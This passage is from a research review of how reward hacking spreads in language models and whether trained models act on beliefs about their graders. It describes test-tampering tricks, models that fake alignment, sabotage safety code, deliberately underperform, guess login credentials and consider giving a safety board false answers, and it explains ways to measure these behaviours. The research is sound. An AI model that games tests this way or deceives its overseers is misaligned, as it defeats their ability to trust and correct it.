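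Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether gaming would spread further. They trained models on a series of tasks that became steadily easier to game, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the models rewrote this code without being trained to, though in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. Retraining them not to game the earlier tasks didn't eliminate the behaviour. The review cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

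*Countdown-Code* found a much larger effect between two kinds of programming task. Its models learned to cheat on number puzzles, first from a few examples and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did so by cheating rose from 4 to 41 per cent in one model and from 3 to 38 per cent in another. In a third, it was 3 per cent after the examples and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning, so the examples alone don't explain the spread.

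Models cheated differently on the two tasks. On the puzzles, the model whose share reached 38 per cent on HumanEval almost always overwrote the test program. On HumanEval, models copied the expected outputs from the visible tests into their solutions. Penalizing cheating on the puzzles also reduced it on HumanEval, where that model's share fell from 38 to 15 per cent.

Programming and conversation are the most dissimilar tasks between which gaming has spread. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model they call the Hacker to exploit a fixed reward model. The study covered three domains: code gaming, such as hard-coding the outputs that tests expect; sycophancy, measured by whether the model gave up correct answers when a user disagreed; and excessive length.

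| Hacker's training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| Code gaming only | 58.7% | |
| Sycophancy only | | 28.3% |
| All three domains | 68.9% | 59.7% |

To judge the size of this spread, we can compare it with the effect of training on the target task directly. Let $h_B(A)$ be the rate of gaming on task $B$ after training on task $A$, and $h_B(0)$ the rate before training. The transfer ratio is then

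$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{h_B(A)-h_B(0)}{h_B(B)-h_B(0)}$$

The ratio would be near 0 if the habits were separate and near 1 if the model had learned one fully general habit. Beigi and colleagues report that training on all three domains had stronger effects than training on any one. Using the last row of the table in the denominator therefore gives a lower limit on the ratio. That limit is 0.69 (22.5/32.7) from code gaming to sycophancy and 0.43 (24.1/55.5) from sycophancy to code gaming.

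These ratios are high, but the Hacker's training was unusual. The Hacker received extra reward when a second network, the Auditor, misclassified its responses as genuine, so training rewarded concealment as well as high scores. Ordinary training doesn't include this extra reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence that gaming can spread between very different tasks than of how much it normally spreads.

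Skill at finding flaws can spread as well. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to find loopholes in simulated regulations. Models trained directly on two collections of artificial regulations found about 52 per cent of the loopholes in each. A model trained only on historical regulations did more than 15 points better on both, at its best checkpoint. Choosing the best checkpoint inflates the result, but training on historical regulations seems to have taught the model how to search for loopholes and not just a list of them.

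*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found more modest results using four games with different flaws, including one where the model could alter its own score and another where it graded itself. Exploits carried over between games, but only in limited ways.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In Anthropic's best-known experiment on this subject, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined whether a model that cheats on programming tests also misbehaves where there is no test to pass. They published it in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

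The model learned about three tricks before reinforcement learning began:

- ending the program with a success code before the tests could fail;
- returning an object that counts as equal to any value;
- adding a configuration file that changes how the testing software reports results.

In one version of the experiment, the model learned about the tricks from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. In another, the prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. Anthropic then trained the model with reinforcement learning in its own programming environments, where the tricks worked.

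The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also changed elsewhere. It feigned agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for safety research. The documents alone had not raised its misalignment score, so the change came with the cheating. Three measures reduced the spread: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that it may exploit the flaw. With inoculation, the model still cheats and earns the reward, but it misbehaves less elsewhere. The spread must therefore depend partly on how the model interprets its cheating.

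Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. As a control, they ran the same training with the flaws disabled. Most models learned to cheat, but they misbehaved inconsistently in the evaluations. When the prompt described the tricks, the most affected models misbehaved in 4 to 6 per cent of cases, averaged over the evaluations. With the documents, the Olmo models reached 6 to 13 per cent, mainly because of one evaluation in which they framed a colleague. The documents had also raised two models' scores before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't account for all the increase.

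*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* left out the preparation and reached a different result. This 2026 study trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a varied set of flawed programming environments. Both models found some of the flaws without being told about them, and GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment, where the tests were hard to tamper with, it replaced the program that ran commands with one that always reported success.

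The cheating spread unevenly to tasks outside training. Both models gamed held-out environments more often than before, including a chess task and the non-programming part of School of Reward Hacks, a collection of simple tasks that invite gaming. In a maze task, however, they seldom looked for the file that computed the reward, though they could have found and exploited it. They typically tried the first trick they came up with and stopped.

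Misconduct hardly changed in situations where the models had no obvious score to win. On the six evaluations from Anthropic's experiment, both models showed almost no misconduct before or after training, except on one test of whether a model would disrupt its own monitoring. Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed that test even before it learned to cheat.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, had trouble getting models to cheat in the first place. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems whose graders contain 26 kinds of flaw. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed score and a secure grader's score grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that weak tests had missed.

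### What separates the results

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | What the model had met beforehand | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Descriptions of three tricks | Reinforcement learning, Anthropic's programming environments | Broad misconduct |
| Golechha and colleagues | Descriptions of three tricks | Reinforcement learning, programming contests | Inconsistent misconduct |
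| RL-only study | No descriptions | Reinforcement learning, varied programming environments | Gaming of some new tasks, almost no other misconduct |
| EleutherAI, Qwen 3 | Hints in the problems | Reinforcement learning, 26 kinds of flaw | Very slow learning of exploits |
| *Countdown-Code* | Examples of cheating, 1.2% of the data | Supervised, then reinforcement learning on one puzzle | Cheating on other programming tasks |

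Prior knowledge helps a model start cheating, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. GPT-OSS-120b didn't learn to cheat when Golechha and colleagues taught it the tricks through documents alone, but it did when they described the tricks in the prompt. In the RL-only study, it learned without any description, perhaps because the researchers arranged the environments to encourage exploration. EleutherAI's problems contained enough information to work out each exploit, yet the Qwen models rarely used it, seemingly more because they had little tendency to cheat than because they lacked the knowledge.

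EleutherAI measured models' ability to exploit separately from their tendency to do so. It fine-tuned them on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b both succeeded on about 35 per cent of the new kinds. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still exploited about 25 per cent, and Qwen fewer than 5 per cent. Training on the same examples gave the two models similar ability but very different tendencies to use it unprompted, so there may be no single transfer rate for language models in general.

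Whether prior knowledge causes the other misconduct is less clear. Documents about cheating could teach a model to see cheating as one trait of a bad character, so that a model that learns to cheat also takes on the character's other traits. But Anthropic's model also misbehaved in the version without documents. The prompt in that version forbade the tricks, so training may have taught the model to disobey. The RL-only study tested this by adding a strongly worded prohibition partway through training. Cheating dipped and then recovered, and the models showed no new misconduct elsewhere.

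The type of training probably matters more. GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. Supervised training makes a model imitate text it might never have written itself, which may change its general character. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does, and a model may treat its own cheating as part of a game. This explanation is a conjecture, and Anthropic's result shows that reinforcement learning can produce broad misconduct too.

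Supervised training on examples of gaming also leads models to game other tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on nearly harmless examples went on to game tasks where doing so required serious harm. Exploits learned through reinforcement learning can be harder to remove. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that, in several cases, they lasted longer than exploits copied from another model.

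The variety of environments is the most important difference for a mix of graders, but it has the weakest evidence. The researchers in the RL-only study expected varied flaws to teach their models to look for flaws in general rather than memorize a few tricks. They concluded that their models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them. They also suggest that a few tricks that always work might be more likely to give a model the identity of a cheat. But Anthropic's environments were probably varied too, and the model trained on them misbehaved broadly.

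No published experiment seems to have varied the number of flawed environments while keeping the amount of training fixed. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) made a similar comparison for ordinary ability, training one model on 20,000 problems from a single environment and another on 5,000 problems from each of four. The second model did better on mathematics, which neither set of problems covered. Repeating the comparison with a different flaw in each environment would show whether variety also makes gaming more general.

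Published results may give a distorted picture of how often gaming spreads. One researcher reported knowing of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce broad misconduct by teaching models to cheat through reinforcement learning.

### Three explanations of a spread

A model that has learned to game one task may game a new one because the two graders share a flaw, so the same trick works on both. It may instead have become more willing to cheat in general, or it may have learned to work out what a grader checks and applied that skill to the new grader. These explanations lead to different predictions.

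| Explanation | Form of gaming on the new task | Where nothing is scored | After developers repair a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw | The same trick | The habit may persist but gains nothing | The old trick continues until training removes it |
| Willingness to cheat | Any available trick | Dishonesty increases too | The model looks for other ways to cheat |
| Modelling the grader | Whatever this grader seems to miss | Little change | The model switches to a remaining flaw, or does the task |

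Shared grading flaws could explain much of the spread of gaming between programming tasks. Reading the test file and returning the expected answers works in many environments, and a set of such tricks would explain why the models in the RL-only study did well on some new tasks and poorly on others. This pattern is also consistent with models learning separate habits, if one habit covers all of programming.

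It is harder to see what hard-coding a program's output has in common with giving in to a user who disagrees. Beigi and colleagues found some evidence that they are different exploits by testing how well an Auditor trained on one domain could tell genuine responses from exploits in another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Auditor scored 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when either domain was code gaming. The exploits left different traces inside the reward model, yet the effects of training on code gaming spread most strongly to the other domains.

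A general willingness to cheat would account for that, and for the misconduct in Anthropic's experiment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) offers evidence for this, using a method that changes a model's internal activations along a direction associated with cheating on programming tasks. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds on 91 examples, the method also worked on 309 tasks in ordinary language. Pushing the model towards cheating made it lie more in short stories whose main character had to answer an awkward question. Pushing it the other way made it more honest, but the effect was smaller. Cheating and lying therefore seem to share some internal basis, at least in that model. However, the RL-only study found no other misconduct, so training on one doesn't necessarily bring out the other.

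*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a recent survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), supports the third explanation. It argues that gaming can carry over to other tasks once a model represents its evaluator as something distinct from the task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this change during training. They trained models on programming problems with the same three flaws as in Anthropic's experiment, and at each stage asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and how the model might exploit the grader.

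In their main model, the ability to answer these questions improved in that order, and all three improved before cheating became common. At step 40 of one example, the model returned an object that equals everything and treated this as a proper solution. By step 140 it returned the same object but stated that it had not solved the problem. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* describes a similar shift under supervised training, where 62.5 per cent of exploits at an early stage did not mention exploiting anything, compared with 16.7 per cent later. A policy can thus start using a trick by accident and later learn why it works.

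When Beigi, Jin and Huang fixed some of the grader's flaws, the model exploited the remaining ones. An accurate grader suppressed the cheating, but the model could still describe the flaws when asked, and it soon cheated again when the flawed grader returned. A model that had learned only a fixed trick wouldn't adapt this way. The same measure of the model's knowledge about the grader rose and fell with misconduct on other tasks, but this is weaker evidence, because anything else that changed during training could produce the same correlation.

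If GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 were modelling the grader, that would also explain why they gamed new tasks mainly where they could easily tell how the score worked. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of both models trained to cheat responded more to beliefs about the grader, though the effect was far smaller in Kimi K2.5. But a policy that modelled graders well and tried to satisfy them should have looked for the reward file in the maze task.

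If gaming spreads for either of the last two reasons, independent errors offer less protection than the averaging argument suggests. For example, if 20 environments each have a different flaw that adds 0.4 to the score, a trick that exploits one flaw raises the average score by only 0.02, but a habit of looking for flaws that succeeds half the time raises it by 0.2. All the graders reward this habit, even though they have no error in common. EleutherAI's 26 separate flaws are close to this situation, but the habit barely developed there under reinforcement learning, presumably because the Qwen models looked for flaws so rarely that training had little to reinforce.

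## Do trained models act on beliefs about the grader?

A model that switches tactics when its grader changes may be acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, but most transfer experiments measured only the tactics. Researchers at OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have looked for the beliefs by counting how often models reason about graders, and by changing what a model believes about its grader to see whether its behaviour changes.

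### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the company's o3 model during a part of its reinforcement learning that came before safety training and aimed only to improve capabilities. They tested checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points in training, and used a second model to search o3's written reasoning for metagaming, or thoughts about scoring and oversight.

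Metagaming became more common on difficult engineering tasks, in games and on alignment tests, which give a model an opportunity to deceive or disobey. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 said it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stage of training included no alignment environments. On the engineering tasks, that share stayed at zero. o3 had come to think about oversight beyond the tasks it was trained on, but what it thought still depended on the task.

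In one test, the model is asked for private answers to a survey that will decide its future powers, then for a copy to give to a safety board. A late checkpoint considered giving the board different answers because nobody seemed able to check, then reasoned that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets. Over training, o3 also searched more often for files belonging to a grader it assumed existed.

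Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test that pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. And o3 didn't get much better at telling tests from real use when asked, which suggests that training changed how readily it thought about oversight more than how well it could recognise oversight.

How much o3 reasoned about being evaluated also depended on the consequences described in the task. In one question-answering test, the model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above a certain threshold. In this test, o3's reasoning about evaluation increased over training, but it did not increase in a second version where a score below the threshold prevents deployment. A simple verbal habit of mentioning evaluations should have grown in both versions, so this result favours the view that policies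 work out what the current grader rewards.

### Why rare reward hacking matters

Over the same period, successful reward hacking stayed very rare across o3's training environments, as far as the researchers could observe. Most of the reward for thinking about graders therefore probably did not come from graders approving work they should have rejected.

Thinking about the grader can also help a policy that does the task honestly. The rule-based checker for MATH-500, for example, erred only by rejecting correct answers. A policy can't exploit that checker with a wrong answer, but it can get more of its correct answers accepted by considering which format the checker will accept. Similarly, a policy that considers what the hidden tests of a programming task might cover may remember to handle an empty input that the prompt didn't mention.

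So a model can learn to think about graders without exploiting an error that they share. This somewhat supports the view that the policy learns to satisfy whichever grader is present, because the view that many graders act as one doesn't require reasoning about graders. But it isn't evidence against shared error, because training could also have amplified a preference for confident wording, which nobody would have counted as a hack.

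More metagaming didn't lead to more misconduct either. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran two of the evaluations from Anthropic's experiment on cheating and broader misconduct, and found no misaligned behaviour in o3.

### Before and after safety training

The table compares the late checkpoint with the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. The first test gives the model an impossible programming task and records whether it falsely reports success.

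| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| High score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In the last test, the researchers couldn't yet tell whether o3 had become honest for the reasons its developers intended or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the second test, the misaligned action was answering badly on purpose, which the released model seemed to do partly to avoid the restriction on its deployment. A model that valued only its score would have no reason to lower it, so this behaviour suggests that the model either had another goal or guessed wrong about what the test rewarded.

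If o3 had a single general disposition towards graders, and safety training weakened it, metagaming should have fallen on all three tests. The mixed changes are consistent with a policy that learns separate habits for different kinds of task. They could also come from a general disposition to satisfy graders, if safety training taught o3 that graders reward different things in different settings.

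Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use than in the tests. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's programming agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. The two samples came from different models. Reviewers also looked only at cases that an automatic monitor had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Even so, the difference from the tests is large enough to suggest that the setting strongly affects how often models metagame.

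### How to change a model's belief about its grader

A model's written reasoning can't establish that a belief about the grader affects its behaviour. On tests designed to set graders against users or developers, two checkpoints of o3 mentioned the grader's wishes in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so some of those actions came without any mention of the grader's wishes. A model may also write about the grader's wishes and then not act on them.

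The obvious experiment is to state a grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint of o3 for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But capable models often suspect that such prompts are tests. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was shown a grader's preference that conflicted with a user's, it decided that it was being tested and wrote the code the user preferred. It may have done this out of loyalty to the user or to please whoever was running the test.

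Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model by further training. Their method works as follows.

1. The researchers choose two equally good ways of writing code. For example, a Python program can build a list in one line, with a list comprehension, or step by step, with a loop.
2. A language model writes thousands of documents from an invented world, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts. Some of them state that OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions, and others that users prefer loops. None describes an AI model acting on these preferences, so the trained model can't simply imitate what it has read.
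3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. Both copies get the same programming tasks, which mention neither preference, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The *grader gap* is the difference between the two counts:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

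Here $R$ is the share of responses with feature $f$, in this case comprehensions. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative, and in the second, these preferences are reversed.

Suppose a model follows the grader's preference in 40 per cent of its responses and the users' preference in 10 per cent. In the remaining half it ignores both and uses comprehensions 60 per cent of the time, as it did before. The first copy then uses comprehensions in 40 + 30 = 70 per cent of responses and the second in 10 + 30 = 40 per cent, so the gap is 30 points. In general, if $g$ is the share of responses that follow the grader, $u$ the share that follow the other party and $b$ the model's ordinary rate, then

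$$\text{gap} = \big[g + (1-g-u)\,b\big] - \big[u + (1-g-u)\,b\big] = g - u$$

The model's usual tendency to use comprehensions cancels out in the gap, which measures how much more often the model follows the grader than the other party. A gap of zero doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that followed the grader in half of its responses and the users in the other half would also have a gap of zero.

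The second party has opposing wishes because a model may otherwise infer what one party wants from what another wants. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must want to comply and began using comprehensions. Without an opposing party, a model that served its users could likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

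Gaps in percentage points also have a ceiling. A model that already uses comprehensions 95 per cent of the time can use them at most 5 points more, however strongly it believes that the grader likes them. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare checkpoints by the difference in log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, which has no such limit. In the example above, the gap in log-odds is 0.85 + 0.41, or about 1.25.

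To check the method, they trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured graders over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because GPT-OSS-120b had leaned that way before the extra training. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing versions of one model than for measuring how strongly a single version seeks reward.

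### The grader gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stage of o3's training. They used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Each combination required its own copy, making 36 per checkpoint, and the researchers tested these copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

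The average gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. If o3 had merely become better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to any authority they described, the gaps among those three should have grown too. The researchers also considered whether longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents. They concluded that neither this nor the other alternatives they tested could explain the growing gap between the grader and the other parties.

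The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. Those two may provoke less reward-seeking, or they may be less likely to bring the invented facts to mind. In some settings the copies seldom recalled what they had learned, although they could repeat it when asked. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't seek reward.

These results favour the view that the policy learns to satisfy whichever grader is present, since a fixed habit, whether general or separate, wouldn't change with the documents. The copies had only learned a new fact about the grader, with no reward for following the documents, and the late checkpoint acted on that fact more than the early one did.

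### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. The copies then faced a programming task that they needed a certain editing tool to finish, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often they broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per copy. The log-odds are calculated from the rounded percentages.

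| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

In the test with pressure to falsify records, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing. The model may already have assumed that graders reward only results. That would be reasonable for a model trained on programming tasks, since a test suite runs the finished code and can't detect a broken promise. After the model read documents about an honest grader, the rate fell to 9 per cent, which suggests that much of the dishonesty in this setting depended on a belief about graders. All graders that check only results miss broken promises.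 A policy that had simply learned a habit from this shared error would also have broken the promise at first, but it should have kept doing so after reading the documents.

The documents described situations much like the test, which may have made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. The researchers suspect the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, because both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise far less often than the unmodified checkpoint did. This would affect each copy's rate more than the gap between them, since both copies' documents described the same conflict.

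The large gap at the late checkpoint is evidence that the model seeks reward. It doesn't show whether the model values reward for itself or as a means to something else, so it isn't evidence of scheming.

### A check on known reward hackers

If the gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in models that have learned to game their graders. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to tamper with test files when it trained them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks scored by tests. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap for comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks and averaged it over the three parties opposed to the grader.

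| Model | Gap before training to hack | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

By the formula above, a gap of 33 points means that GPT-OSS-120b initially followed the grader in between 33 and 67 per cent of its responses, depending on how often it followed the other party. For a gap of 86 points, the range is 86 to 93 per cent. These ranges assume that the model follows at most one party in each response.

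The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, and learning only to tamper with tests would not explain why a model changed its programming style to suit a grader. So GPT-OSS-120b had probably learned something more general, which is evidence against purely separate habits, at least within programming. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 matches Redwood Research's impression that this model took up reward-seeking more slowly and reasoned about it less openly. But the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company. Kimi K2.5's gaps were also small or even negative on one of the other sets of tasks.

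### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has measured something related, which it calls grader awareness, in its own models. These measurements test reward-seeking less directly than the grader gap does, but they come from another company's training runs and use different methods.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples from early in training of the model reasoning about a grader. In one, the model had to write a promotional post without hashtags and listed what "the grader probably checks", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. In another, the user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the problem. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model.

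Anthropic looked for unwritten reasoning using a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. It applied the tool to 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5 per cent of episodes, the descriptions indicated thoughts about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned. In 0.5 per cent, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader, though some of those prompts mentioned grading. The tool can produce descriptions with no basis in the model's activations, and Anthropic doesn't trust it to give precise rates.

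Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 goes further, because it includes an experiment on cause and effect. Anthropic divided its programming environments by the risk that a policy could exploit a language-model grader. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk environments and increased there over training, while attempts to exploit the grader appeared almost exclusively there. The researchers then suppressed a pattern of activity associated with writing code for a grader. Three habits became less frequent:

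- describing minor decisions as judgement calls;
- drawing attention to its own good conduct;
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions.

The model's reward also fell, although the substance of its solutions stayed much the same. Graders had apparently been rewarding these habits, which have no obvious use.

In this case, the views that many graders act as one and that policies satisfy the current grader may both be right. If several language-model graders reward the same kinds of self-presentation, they share an error, and the policy may exploit it by reasoning about graders rather than by reflex. But when Anthropic rewrote the training prompts to resemble real use, the habits declined, although grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else about the training prompts must therefore have triggered part of the behaviour, as the view that policies learn separate habits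 would predict. The version of the model that Anthropic analysed also differed from the released one in important ways.

Grader awareness doesn't always rise during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model already wrote about graders in most of its long programming episodes when reinforcement learning began. The rate, which excludes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, then stayed roughly constant, so whatever made the model think about graders so often must have happened earlier in its development. In environments that train the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was about 5 per cent at the end of training.

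Like o3, Mythos 5.1 often thought about graders but rarely cheated successfully. On a large group of programming environments, it earned reward by cheating in about 0.06 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier Claude models. It tried to cheat far more often. On environments it shared with recent models, a classifier flagged roughly 20 per cent of its episodes, and up to 28 per cent of the other models', for trying to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to secure environments as to the model's restraint.

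The same training run also produced behaviour that a fixed habit could explain. A small fraction of its computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, which rewarded guesses such as "admin". When Anthropic tested its models on new tasks with a login screen, all of them tried to guess the credentials in every attempt. Training on a varied mix of tasks should remove a trick that is rewarded in only a few environments, if the policy also tries it where it fails. The guessing may have persisted because most tasks have no login screen on which a guess could fail. But the earlier models guessed just as often, so the test can't show how much this run contributed.

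### Whether variety is the cause

Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would remove reward-seeking. A policy that correctly anticipates each grader scores as well as one that does what its developers intend, so training in more environments can't penalize the first without also penalizing the second. This weakens the case that variety protects the intended task, but only for policies that anticipate graders correctly, because honest work still scores higher when a policy guesses wrongly.

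These studies can't show whether a greater variety of environments makes reward-seeking more likely, as the toy model of many environments predicts. The increase over o3's training comes from a single run, with no control run that used fewer environments, and later checkpoints had received more training of every kind. The results could have looked the same if a few programming environments with predictable graders had caused the whole increase. Anthropic's finding that awareness grew mainly in environments with exploitable graders makes this explanation plausible.

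Redwood Research trained the two reward hackers only on programming tasks, yet GPT-OSS-120b ended with a gap of 86 points. A policy can therefore become highly responsive to its beliefs about graders without training on many fields.
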